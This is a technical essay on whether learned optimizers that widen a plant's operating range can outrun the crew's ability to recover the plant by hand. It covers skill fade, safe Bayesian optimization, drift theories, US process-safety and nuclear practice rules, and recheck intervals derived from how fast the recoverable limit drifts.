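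APC can hide the loss of skill from turnover. Strobhar says that it acts like an experienced operator whoever is on duty, and he sees it as a possible answer to the wave of retirements. As with Honeywell's control-room software, this helps only while the software is running. Strobhar also quotes an operator as saying that APC makes good operators better and bad ones worse. Steady production is therefore no evidence that new staff are as skilled as those who retired.

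Veterans who leave also take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which valve sticks in cold weather or which reading to distrust during a restart. Experience with rare events is the hardest to pass on. Suppose a fifth of a plant's operators leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there. Of those who handled a particular upset, about a third are still there after five years and a tenth after ten. If only one of four shifts was on duty at the time, about 8 percent of the plant's operators have handled it after five years.

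A plant that relies on its staff's memories can also lose the knowledge it needs from a rare event even when experienced people stay. Klostermann and colleagues describe an accident at a chemical plant during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The operators could not keep a flammable material cool enough to stop it from decomposing, and it caught fire, endangering people up to 1.5 miles (2.4 km) away. Severe flooding had hit the site before, and the staff had prepared for the hurricane. But none of the experienced operators remembered how severe the earlier flooding had been, so they did not recognize the danger.

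Absence has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Klostermann and colleagues quote a chemical plant worker who said that supervisors try to schedule staff so that everyone does everything regularly. Sometimes a person is still away for a long time, and the knowledge is lost. If only one member of a shift can diagnose a certain upset quickly, the time the shift takes to diagnose it depends on whether that person is at work.

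The average time across shifts can improve while the recoverable region shrinks. Suppose all four shifts at the example reactor need 15 minutes. Over a year, three of them practice and cut their time to 11 minutes, while the fourth loses its most experienced operator and now needs 25. The average improves from 15 to 14.5 minutes, but the limit falls from 291 to 285 °C. The owner could move an experienced operator to the fourth shift, which might slow another shift by a minute or two but still raise the limit.

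A new operator needs full training on the recovery, including diagnosis. Some petrochemical companies have set up simulator programs for console operators. SIOP's *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency* describes one, developed in the United States and being introduced at sites in other countries, as a response to skill loss linked to automation. Training takes time, so the owner must have enough skill on site to last until the new operators are ready.

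### Why better automation can leave a weaker reserve

An owner who understands this may still let the crew's skill decline, because the skill earns little while the software works. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, built a mathematical model of that decision. In the model, an organization must catch errors in its work using human experts and an automated checker that sometimes fails. It pays for practice and training, and it bears the full harm of every error it misses. Their results come from simulations of error checking, not from measurements at a plant.

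In the model, evidence from different sources adds up:

total evidence = baseline + human skill + checker.

The baseline, 0.25, is what people can see without special training. If the organization accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors it detects is

detection = Φ(√(total evidence) − 1.645),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

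The detection curve flattens as evidence accumulates, so skill adds little when the checker is already very good. With a weak checker, worth 2.25, an organization with a human skill of 0.48 detects 53 percent of errors, and one more unit of skill would raise this to 64 percent. With a strong checker, worth 16, it detects 99.3 percent, and the same unit would add only 0.2 percentage points. The extra unit would add about 16 points during an outage, but outages are uncommon and the training costs money all the time. An organization that minimizes its total expected cost therefore trains less when it has a better checker.

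Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each then had an outage after a long period without one:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with the checker | Detection at the start of an outage | Detection 10 periods into the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 percent | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Medium | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
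| Strong | 0 percent | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

Over a long history that includes outages, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the weak checker. It does worse only during outages, especially at the start, before new training takes effect.

For a plant, the crew's skill matters most at the start of a takeover. An optimizer may be out of service for weeks, which is long enough to retrain a crew, but the crew of the example reactor has only minutes to respond to an upset. If the upset and the takeover happen together, the crew has to rely on the skill it already has.

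The comparison is limited because a plant optimizer chooses setpoints instead of checking for errors, and the model does not include how fast people act. Its central result also depends on people and software being substitutes. A better tool may lead the owner to invest more in skill if it makes expert judgment more valuable, for example by showing operators something only an expert can interpret. The argument applies to a plant where a better optimizer leaves the crew less to do and the owner trains only as much as the expected losses justify.

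An owner could instead set a minimum skill level that the crew must meet whenever an outage begins. In the model, requiring people to always be able to detect at least half of the errors unaided does not raise total cost with the weak or medium checker, because those organizations already have enough skill. With the strong checker, the rule raises total cost by about 15 percent, but that organization still has the lowest total cost.

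The minimum has to hold until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and training that starts when the outage begins first helps four periods later. The organization must get through four decisions on the skill it already has. If it starts exactly at the minimum, which the example sets at 1, its skill is 0.90 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth. To be at 1 for the fourth decision, it has to start at

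1 / 0.9³ = 1.372,

or 37 percent above the minimum. Practice during the outage would reduce this, as would qualified help that arrives sooner. The loss rate and the delay are made up for illustration, so a plant owner would have to measure both.

Turnover speeds up the loss of skill. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and departures remove another 10 percent of what remains. Only 81 percent then remains after each period, so to have the minimum after three periods, the organization has to start with 1 / 0.81³, or 1.88 times the minimum. Training already under way counts toward the requirement if it finishes in time. An owner who knows that two operators will retire in the spring can therefore hold a smaller reserve by training their replacements over the winter.

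## Whether an operating range that grows on its own data is a hazard

Fouling and fading skills lower the highest temperature from which a crew can recover the example reactor, while the optimizer's operating range may be rising toward that limit. Retraining makes the model's predictions more certain near the edge of the range its data covers. The owner can then justify a wider permitted range, and the optimizer moves to the new edge. Nothing in this cycle requires anyone to test whether the weakest shift could recover the plant from there.

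### Where the range and the limit cross

Suppose the owner lets the top of the permitted range rise by 2 °C a month from 280 °C as data accumulate. Meanwhile, fouling takes 5 percent of the cooling capacity over a year, which lowers the highest recoverable temperature by 0.59 °C a month. After t months,

top of the range = 280 + 2t,

highest recoverable temperature = 291 − 0.59t.

The optimizer's temperature limit reaches the highest temperature from which the crew can recover at t = 11/2.59, or about 4.2 months, when both are 288.5 °C. After six months the optimizer may run at 292 °C, where the crew would have less than 10 minutes for a recovery that takes 15.

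The growth of the range contributes more to this than the fouling does. If the cooling stayed clean, the lines would still cross after 5.5 months. If the cooling fouled but the range stayed fixed at 280 °C, they would cross after almost 19 months. If the crew also became half a minute slower each month, the growing range would cross the limit after 3.7 months.

Practice could preserve the original margin of 11 °C for only about two months. The shift would have to become more than 4 minutes faster every month, and it needs at least 6 minutes to carry out its moves.

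The control screen doesn't show when the plant leaves the range of states that operators can recover. The temperature stays on target, and the model's predictions near the edge of the operating range are better than they were a month before.

The growth rate is an assumption, and a real range might stop growing earlier. If temperatures above 286 °C brought no extra profit, the optimizer would not need to go higher, and fouling would take eight and a half months to bring the limit down to that temperature. The owner also has to approve each increase, or a rule that makes increases automatic, so the danger depends on what evidence the owner accepts.

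### What SafeOpt guarantees

Some algorithms deliberately expand an operating range and come with proofs of safety. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of methods that find good settings in few trials, calls SafeOpt's way of identifying safe settings the most popular.

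SafeOpt begins with a few settings that engineers know to be safe. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every setting, tried or untried. If some safety score has to stay above a threshold, the algorithm computes

cautious estimate = prediction − β × standard deviation,

where a larger β means more caution. The safe set contains every setting whose cautious estimate is above the threshold. SafeOpt chooses its next trial from this set, looking for settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set. As with the uncertainty rule described earlier, the set spreads outward from the start.

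Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety limits at once. Their version needs a safe starting point, since the first trial could otherwise do damage. Each trial must return a measurement, possibly noisy, of every safety quantity. These quantities must also change gradually from one setting to the next, or a safe trial would give no information about nearby settings.

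*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) describes a simpler variant that limits each step using only the largest possible measurement error and the steepest possible change in the output as the setting changes. Suppose a reactor's peak temperature must stay within 290 °C, measurements are off by at most 1 °C, and the peak rises by at most 1.5 °C per degree of setpoint. A trial at a setpoint of 285 °C gives a measured peak of 286 °C. The true peak is then at most 287 °C, which leaves 3 °C, so the next trial can go 2 °C higher. At 287 °C the measured peak is 288 °C, and the next step can be only 0.67 °C. If the measured peak stays 1 °C above the setpoint, the steps keep shrinking and the setpoint never passes 288 °C.

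An operating range that grows on measured data can therefore stop growing at a limit, provided the algorithm measures the quantity that the limit protects. If fouled cooling slowed the crew, however, they could recover this reactor only from 284 °C or below. An algorithm that measures peak temperature would expand the range past that point without slowing down.

In principle, SafeOpt could use the crew's margin (time available minus time needed) as its safety quantity, because Berkenkamp and colleagues allow any quantity that a trial can measure. They also let the safe settings depend on circumstances, such as a quadrotor's flying speed, and the shift on duty could be another. But each trial would then have to include a timed recovery by the crew. Normal operation produces millions of temperature readings but no timed recoveries.

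SafeOpt is less safe in practice than in theory, even for the quantities it measures. According to Fiedler and colleagues, earlier implementations replaced the β that the proofs require with a rule of thumb, usually 2. Calculating a valid β requires an upper bound on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, and engineers cannot currently derive this bound from what they know about a plant. Fiedler and colleagues found that both problems caused safety violations in simulations.

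Simulations by the automation company ABB and KTH, a Swedish university, had more favorable results. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) combines a rough linear model of a process with a Gaussian process that learns what the linear model misses during operation. On a simple two-variable system, the set of states the method certified as safe grew by 27.7 percent over 12 rounds, and the system stayed within its limits. On a simulated process with three connected water tanks, all levels stayed between 45 and 87 percent. Without the safety layer, one level fell to 44.8 percent.

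In the first three rounds on the simple system, the model's 95 percent intervals contained only 37 percent of the test points. The system stayed within its limits anyway, perhaps because the certificate is conservative in other ways. Tonini and colleagues warn that a model that underestimates its uncertainty can produce an overly optimistic safe set. "Safe" here means that the process variables stay within limits under automatic control, so the results don't show what would happen if an operator took over.

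### What uneventful hours and drills can prove

An owner may object that months of trouble-free running at the new operating points must count for something. They do count as evidence about how often upsets happen. If upsets occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in T hours is exp(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

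upper bound on λ = 3.0 / T.

After 8,000 hours without an upset, the upper bound on the upset rate is 0.000375 an hour, or about 3.3 a year, so eleven months without an upset don't rule out a rate of three a year. Hours at the old setpoints are also weak evidence about the new ones if upsets are more likely there. If the optimizer has spent only the last 500 hours at its newest edge, the upper bound for that edge is 52 upsets a year.

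The same record contains no evidence that the crew can recover the plant from an upset, because the crew has not attempted a recovery. Suppose an upset occurs once a year on average and the crew always fails to recover the plant. The chance of 8,000 hours without a failed recovery is still 40 percent. If the crew fails half the time, the chance is 63 percent.

T2 Laboratories' reactor exploded in 2007 after its cooling failed. T2 had increased the load by a third after 41 batches, according to ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023), and the explosion came in the 175th, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. T2 had therefore completed 133 batches at the larger load. Even if all of them had gone smoothly, that record could not have ruled out an explosion rate of one in 45 batches.

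Not all of T2's completed batches went smoothly. ioMosaic mentions unexpected temperature rises after the increase, and the trade site TheBigRedGuide quotes a CSB official who spoke of near-misses during earlier production. These events were better evidence of danger than the number of batches completed, but T2 did not recognize what they meant.

A smaller increase contributed to a runaway reaction at Grimsby, England, in 1992. A summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers lists as a critical factor an earlier 10 percent increase in batch size, which slightly raised the temperature at the end of the reaction. The temperature then went beyond the instrument's range, so staff had no early warning. Both accidents show that expansion backed by routine success can be dangerous. Because people chose the larger batches in both cases, the accidents don't show how often a learned optimizer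 would make a dangerous expansion.

Drills can supply the missing evidence, though it takes many. If the true success rate were 95 percent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95^n. This first falls below 5 percent at n = 59. An owner who wants 95 percent confidence that a crew succeeds at least 95 percent of the time therefore needs 59 drills without a failure. Other targets need these numbers:

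| Success rate to demonstrate | Drills needed with no failures | Drills needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

A shift that drills once a month would need almost five years to complete 59 drills, and by then both its members and the equipment would have changed. Five drills is a more realistic number for one shift, but five successes in five drills show with 95 percent confidence only that the shift's success rate is above 55 percent. Pooling results from all the shifts is faster but can hide a weak shift. If three shifts always succeed and the fourth fails one drill in five, the average success rate is 95 percent.

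Timing the drills gets more out of each one. Suppose a shift's times in ten drills average 9 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, the owner can be 95 percent confident that 95 percent of recoveries take less than

9 + 2.91 × 1.5 = 13.4 minutes,

where 2.91 is the standard statistical factor for ten measurements. That is within the 15 minutes that the example allows. The weak point is the assumption of a normal distribution. A crew that usually takes 9 minutes but now and then misdiagnoses the upset and takes 30 may not show this in ten drills.

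### Letting the safe set shrink

SafeOpt has a further problem on an aging plant, because a setting that has entered its safe set stays there. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that the algorithm combines each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so later uncertainty cannot remove a setting. This makes sense if the plant never changes. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2024), Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe changed the behavior of small drones during tuning. Settings that had been safe became unsafe, and the standard method could fail.

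*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that can remove settings from its safe set after adding them. Its model treats two measurements as less closely related the further apart they are in time as well as in setting, so old measurements lose weight. The algorithm also assumes a maximum change in each safety quantity per time step and subtracts it as a margin. The safe set contracts unless new measurements confirm that the settings at its edge are still safe.

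Suppose drills with clean cooling show that the crew's temperature limit for the example reactor is 291 °C, which leaves a margin of 3 °C at 288 °C. If the limit can fall by at most 0.59 °C a month, the drills support operation at 288 °C for about five months. After that, 288 °C has to be removed from the safe set, however smoothly the reactor has been running.

An algorithm of this kind could also follow a compressor's surge limit as wear raises the lowest safe flow. But its caution can exclude settings that are still safe. If fouling actually lowered the reactor's limit by only 0.3 °C a month, the crew could recover the reactor from 288 °C for ten months, but the algorithm would remove that setting from the safe set after five unless new drills confirmed it. The usual measure of such a loss is regret, which *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) defines as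 the difference between the best result possible at a given time and the result the algorithm achieved. Cumulative regret is the sum of these differences over the whole run.

Ignoring change can raise regret too, because an algorithm that trusts outdated measurements can miss the best setting as well as the safety limit.

The assumed maximum change in the limits is critical. In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) proved for a broad class of problems that an algorithm can avoid every violation if the limits move by no more than a known amount per step and it keeps a margin of at least that amount. The algorithm must also start from a safe point and learn after each step where the limit was. They note that safety may be impossible to guarantee when changes are large and sudden.

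Fouling usually lowers the recoverable temperature limit gradually, but a change in the crew may lower it suddenly. If a shift loses its most experienced operator and its response time rises from 15 to 25 minutes, the limit with clean cooling falls by 6 °C in a day, ten times the monthly drop from fouling. A margin based on the fouling rate would be far too small to cover this.

Holzapfel and colleagues handle abrupt changes differently. Their algorithm compares each result with its prediction, and if the two differ too much, it discards the safe set, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. The proof assumes that the algorithm detects every relevant change and that the backup is safe in all conditions. Neither assumption holds when the crew loses skill. An operator's departure doesn't affect the reactor's temperature or yield while the optimizer is running, so the algorithm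 would not detect it. The crew is also part of the backup, so a loss of skill can make the backup unsafe.

Later work extends these ideas but does not close this gap. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) also models change over time, for groups of controllers that influence one another. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) and *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) present methods that adjust limits to suit predicted conditions instead of waiting for a violation. Similarly, a forecast of fouling could be used to lower the reactor's limit before the cooling got worse.

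*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the idea closest to the recoverable region. Its method predicts when conditions will change too fast for the software to adapt, and keeps the software away from states where that would happen. Both ideas compare the time available with the time needed in much the same way, but in the paper the software has to respond in time, whereas after a takeover the crew does.

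### Does this resemble drift in organizations?

Operating ranges widened gradually long before plants used learned optimizers, as with the small capacity improvements that Coward describes. In a 1997 article, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out one theory of how organizations move toward accidents. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from economic failure and workers push away from unacceptable workload, so practice tends to move toward unsafe performance. Each person makes sensible local adjustments, often without seeing how others have already used up the safety margin.

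*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Engineers analyzed the damage each time and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgment easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

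Rasmussen's account of the pressures fits the optimizer well. He inferred the pressure to cut costs from people's behavior, and in the optimizer it is written into the objective. Workload pressure is also present, and it led the operators of Google's data centers to ask for the software to take direct control. But the migration he described happens through many small adjustments that nobody approves or adds up. The optimizer's moves are recorded in the plant's historian, and software can enforce the permitted range exactly, so a plant owner can stop this drift far more easily than a manager can stop informal changes in how people work.

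Vaughan's account fits less well, because it depends on people explaining away warning signs. T2's temperature rises were such signs, but the reactor in the crossing example produces none, and everyone can follow the rules until the first upset. Her theory applies better to the owner's approvals. An owner who has widened the range four times without trouble may find it hard to refuse a fifth request, even though none of the previous four tested a recovery.

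The published accounts of cooling systems partly support this. The operator of the Chinese data center justified expanding the range by performance in normal operation, and Gamble and Gao justified it by the maturing of the technology. Neither account gives a test of human recovery as the reason for expanding, but neither reports any harm from expansion. Cases like these are a general difficulty for theories of drift, which researchers derive largely from accidents. The many organizations that widened their limits and had no accident leave little to study. The theories help explain how a range could outgrow the crew's ability to recover, but an owner can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

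### The case for a wider range

Expansion can also make a plant safer. Over the 12 rounds of Tonini and colleagues' simulation, the model's typical prediction error fell by 97 percent, and from the fourth round on, its 95 percent intervals contained all the test points. Exploration moved the estimated limit and also made the estimate more reliable. If a disturbance pushes the reactor to 290 °C, an optimizer with data only up to 285 °C has to extrapolate and may hand control to the crew at the worst moment, while one with good data at 290 °C may be able to bring the reactor back by itself.

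If a better model prevents upsets, it can make up for a somewhat weaker crew. The expected number of failed recoveries a year is

upsets per year × probability that the crew fails.

Suppose the old range brings two upsets a year and the crew fails in 5 percent of them, which gives 0.1 failures a year. If the wider range brings only one upset every two years, the crew could fail in up to 20 percent of them before the owner was worse off. To use this argument, though, the owner needs an estimate of the crew's failure rate at the new operating points, and hours without upsets don't provide one. The crew also gets less practice when there are fewer upsets, so the failure rate may keep rising after the owner has estimated it.

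New operating points may also be further from danger. If data showed that the reactor could make the same product at 276 °C with a different feed rate, the crew would have 40 minutes with clean cooling, compared with 33 at 280 °C. Safety and profit do not always conflict. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes earlier work by Hickman and colleagues on an algorithm that looks for setpoints that still work when the control system misses them slightly. In case studies that included a bioreactor and an evaporator, its setpoints yielded up to 50 percent more profit than those from ordinary optimization and broke far fewer limits.

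Freezing the range also has risks. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out that fixed limits can become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. Fouling alone eventually takes a reactor held at 280 °C out of the recoverable region, even if nobody widens the range. If 280 °C were also the lower limit of the permitted range, the optimizer could not move to a cooler, safer setpoint. A frozen range that is too strict reduces output without improving safety, and managers may later press for one large increase instead of several small ones that crews could practice.

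### When expansion is harmless and when it is hazardous

The same new setpoint can be harmless on one day and hazardous on another. These cases all use the example reactor, which ran at 280 °C before the expansion:

| New setpoint | Condition of plant and crew | Time available | Weakest shift needs | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 °C | Clean cooling, practiced crew | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
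| 288 °C | Clean cooling, practiced crew | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
| 288 °C | 5 percent of cooling lost, practiced crew | 11 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| 288 °C | Clean cooling, crew out of practice | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | No |
| 292 °C | Clean cooling, practiced crew | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | No |

With enough recent data, the optimizer's model could predict yield and temperature with equal confidence in all five cases. That confidence is a good reason to trust the predictions, but it can't be used to distinguish the second case from the fourth, because the reactor is in exactly the same state in both.

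Whether the expansion is a hazard depends first on its direction. Moving away from the temperature limit gives operators more time to respond to this upset, and the owner mainly has to check that it doesn't make some other upset worse. The range should expand toward the limit only as far as the slowest shift has shown it can recover the plant in its current condition without the optimizer.

The hazard also depends on how fast the upset develops. If it takes many hours to become dangerous, expanding the range by a few degrees will rarely leave the crew too little time to recover. If it takes seconds, as compressor surge does, no crew could respond at any setpoint, and safety depends on whether the automatic protection still works at the new operating point. Self-expansion is most dangerous to recovery when the upset leaves the crew tens of minutes, because a few degrees can then decide whether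 they finish in time. A reliable trip makes a failed recovery less harmful, but the plant still goes through a sudden shutdown.

Finally, the permitted range must be able to shrink. Suppose the owner of the reactor in the crossing example stopped widening the range after four months, at 288 °C. The crew could still recover the reactor from that temperature, but about a month later, continued fouling would lower the limit of what they can recover from to 288 °C.

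## How and when to recheck the limits

Being able to shrink the permitted range helps only if the owner finds out in time that it should be smaller. US regulators already require plant owners to run some checks at fixed intervals and others before a change. At chemical plants, none of these checks has to include a timed recovery by the slowest shift. The fixed intervals are also much longer than the few months in which the example reactor can lose its margin.

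### Intervals in the US process-safety rule

The main US rule for hazardous chemical plants is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the workplace regulator OSHA enforces. It covers processes with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. Owners must write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of exceeding them. They must also carry out several checks:

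| Check | When | What the owner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | At least every 5 years | The analysis still matches the current process |
| Refresher training | At least every 3 years | Operators understand and follow current procedures |
| Compliance audit | At least every 3 years | Safety procedures are adequate and in use |
| Operating procedures | Certified every year | The written procedures are current and accurate |
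| Equipment inspection | As good engineering practice and experience require | Equipment is within acceptable limits |
| Review of a change | Before the change | Its technical basis and its effect on safety |

These intervals were in force in August 2026, and OSHA last amended the rule in 2019.

The hazard analysis could cover the crew's response time, because it must address human factors and the team must include someone with experience of that process. But the rule doesn't require the team to measure that time. Refresher training may not measure it either. The employer must record how it verified that each operator understood the training, but a written test could be enough. OSHA's guidance in an appendix recommends simulated control panels on which operators bring an upset plant back to normal, but employers don't have to follow it.

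The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584 covers equipment more closely, with guidance on integrity operating windows, which are limits on process variables that keep equipment from deteriorating unexpectedly. Layton, in PTQ, recommends combining these windows with continuous indicators, such as corrosion rates and furnace operation. Owners could also inspect earlier based on the number of shutdowns or heating and cooling cycles. Layton says some operators have cut unplanned outages by combining windows and indicators with a simulation that tracks the plant, but gives no figures and works for a company that sells such software. An owner can use these windows to see that the equipment is leaving the crew less time, but not to measure how much time the crew needs.

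### Practice and monitoring at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have much stricter practice requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours on shift, including a full tour of the plant, before they return to duty. All licensed operators must pass an operating test every year.

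The standard retraining program also lists 27 kinds of event and maneuver. Operators practice 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. A plant can replace this list with a program based on a systematic analysis of the operators' job, if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

In a plant run by an optimizer, an operator who watched software for five shifts would meet the quarterly requirement, because the hours count time in a licensed position whether or not the operator controls anything by hand. The malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, which is the closest equivalent of a takeover, is on the two-year list, and two years is a long gap for a skill that operators rarely use in between.

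These requirements were in force in July 2026 but may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of February slides from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists a planned revision of the operator-license rules. In July the NRC proposed what it calls its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. None of the 17 key provisions summarized in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) would change how often operators must practice, though the full proposal is more than 550 pages long. One provision would make reviews of plant changes more flexible by letting owners use calculated risk figures to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk.

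NUREG-0711, the NRC's 2012 guide to reviewing how plant designs account for people, comes closest to a procedure for revalidating the recoverable region. Before a new control room goes into service, its owner tests whether crews can run the plant with it. The owner should then monitor crews for the life of the plant to check that the test's conclusions remain true, including that crews can complete important actions in the time allowed. The agency doesn't expect owners to repeat the full test periodically. They should track trends, find the cause of any decline and correct it before it compromises safety. They can use simulator sessions that crews already attend to do this. A chemical plant could copy this approach by running one thorough set of drills when the optimizer starts and shorter ones afterward.

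A practice rule can fail to measure what matters, as aviation shows. Airline pilots in the US need three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. Yet according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should ensure a stated level of unaided ability for as long as help takes to arrive.

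### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. It also advises owners to write procedures for intervening and to add AI failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system.

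The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also expect human oversight to keep people trained for emergencies. The water-tank experiments described earlier suggest that the training value of oversight depends on whether people make predictions or only check results.

The guidance calls for regular reviews with vendors and operators, but it doesn't specify how often to hold drills or how quickly crews must respond. An owner could follow all of it and still not know whether the weakest shift can recover the plant from 288 °C.

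### Slow changes that escape review

The process-safety rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a review of changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Fouling and skill fade happen without anyone deciding to make a change, so neither triggers a review. The list also omits staffing. An employer must train new operators before they run the process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to time the shift again when an experienced member leaves.

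The rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. An owner could classify a new load of the same catalyst this way. Yet fresh catalyst at the old setpoint would leave the example reactor's crew less than 3 minutes to respond in the standard upset. The rule does require a written procedure for starting up after a maintenance shutdown, and the owner can close this gap by including a lower setpoint in that procedure.

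It is less clear whether retraining a model counts as a change that needs review. OSHA's guidance counts computer program revisions as changes, along with changes in operating conditions to improve yield. But it also recognizes that operators need freedom to run the plant within its established limits, and an owner could argue that a retrained model is the same program with new numbers. If the documented upper limit were 295 °C, the optimizer could raise the temperature from 280 to 292 °C without a review.

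Reviewing every retraining would be impractical for a system like the chiller software, which retrained daily. The owner could review the retraining process once and then review an individual model only if it would move the plant more than 1 °C closer to the trip temperature. The owner has to measure that distance from the last reviewed operating point, because otherwise ten models that each moved the plant 0.9 °C closer would all go unreviewed.

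Trials of a wider range need an end date. OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody sets and monitors a time limit.

### An interval derived from drift

Inspectors of vessels and pipes already use the rate of deterioration to decide when to inspect again. OSHA's guidance refers to a formula in industry codes that bases inspection frequency on how fast the metal corrodes. The owner of the example reactor can likewise use how fast the crew's limit drifts to decide when to recheck it.

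Suppose the reactor runs at 288 °C, and fouling lowers the highest recoverable temperature from 291 °C by 0.59 °C a month. Then

time until the margin is gone = (291 − 288) / 0.59 = 5.1 months.

A check at half that time would come at 2.5 months. The crew would then have about 17 minutes for a recovery that takes 15, compared with 20 minutes at the start. Checking then allows for fouling that is up to twice as fast as expected, but not for a delay as well. If testing all the shifts takes a month, the tests should therefore begin after 1.5 months.

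The check doesn't restore any margin. If the owner changes nothing, only 1.5 °C of margin is left after the first check, so by the same rule the second check should follow 1.3 months later and the third about three weeks after that. To keep the interval at 2.5 months, the owner has to either lower the setpoint by as much as the limit has fallen or clean the cooling system.

The interval is very sensitive to the crew's time, which affects both the initial limit and how fast fouling lowers it:

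| Slowest crew needs | Limit with clean cooling | Margin at 288 °C | Margin gone after | Check after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 294 °C | 6 °C | 15.3 months | 7.7 months |
| 15 minutes | 291 °C | 3 °C | 5.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 17 minutes | 289.8 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 20 minutes | 288 °C | 0 °C | Immediately | Before starting |

A crew that needs 20 minutes has no margin on the first day, so no schedule of checks can help. The owner first has to lower the temperature or shorten the time the crew needs.

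Such calculations can seem more precise than they are. The table shows that if an owner measures 15 minutes but the true figure is 17, the margin lasts about half as long as calculated. It is sensible, then, to calculate with the longest time the evidence allows and round the interval down. Even a rough calculation shows that the existing intervals are too long for this reactor, because the yearly certification of procedures would come about seven months after the margin had gone.

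Drifts also add up. If the crew became half a minute slower each month while the cooling fouled, the margin would last 3.2 months and the check would be due after 1.6 months. Like the limit, these intervals assume constant heat release, so a real reactor would probably need shorter ones.

### Schedules, triggers and continuous estimates

An interval based on drift can't cover sudden changes, such as the departure of an experienced operator the day after a check. Owners can also recheck the limit whenever certain events occur, or estimate it continuously from plant data and staff records.

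| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The crew's time and the equipment's condition on the day | Sudden changes between checks | Staff and simulator time, even if nothing has changed |
| Event triggers | The effect of a new model, a cleaning, a departure or a near miss | Gradual drift without an event | Reviews and false alarms |
| Continuous estimates | Heat transfer, catalyst activity, manual practice and who is on shift | Whether the crew can recover the plant in time | Good instruments and someone to maintain the calculation |

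Heat transfer is the easiest of these to estimate continuously. Engineers calculate the coefficient U as

U = heat removed / (area × temperature difference).

If 8 MW of heat crosses 800 square meters with a temperature difference of 20 °C, U is 500 watts per square meter per degree. If the same heat flow later needs a difference of 21.05 °C, U has fallen by 5 percent.

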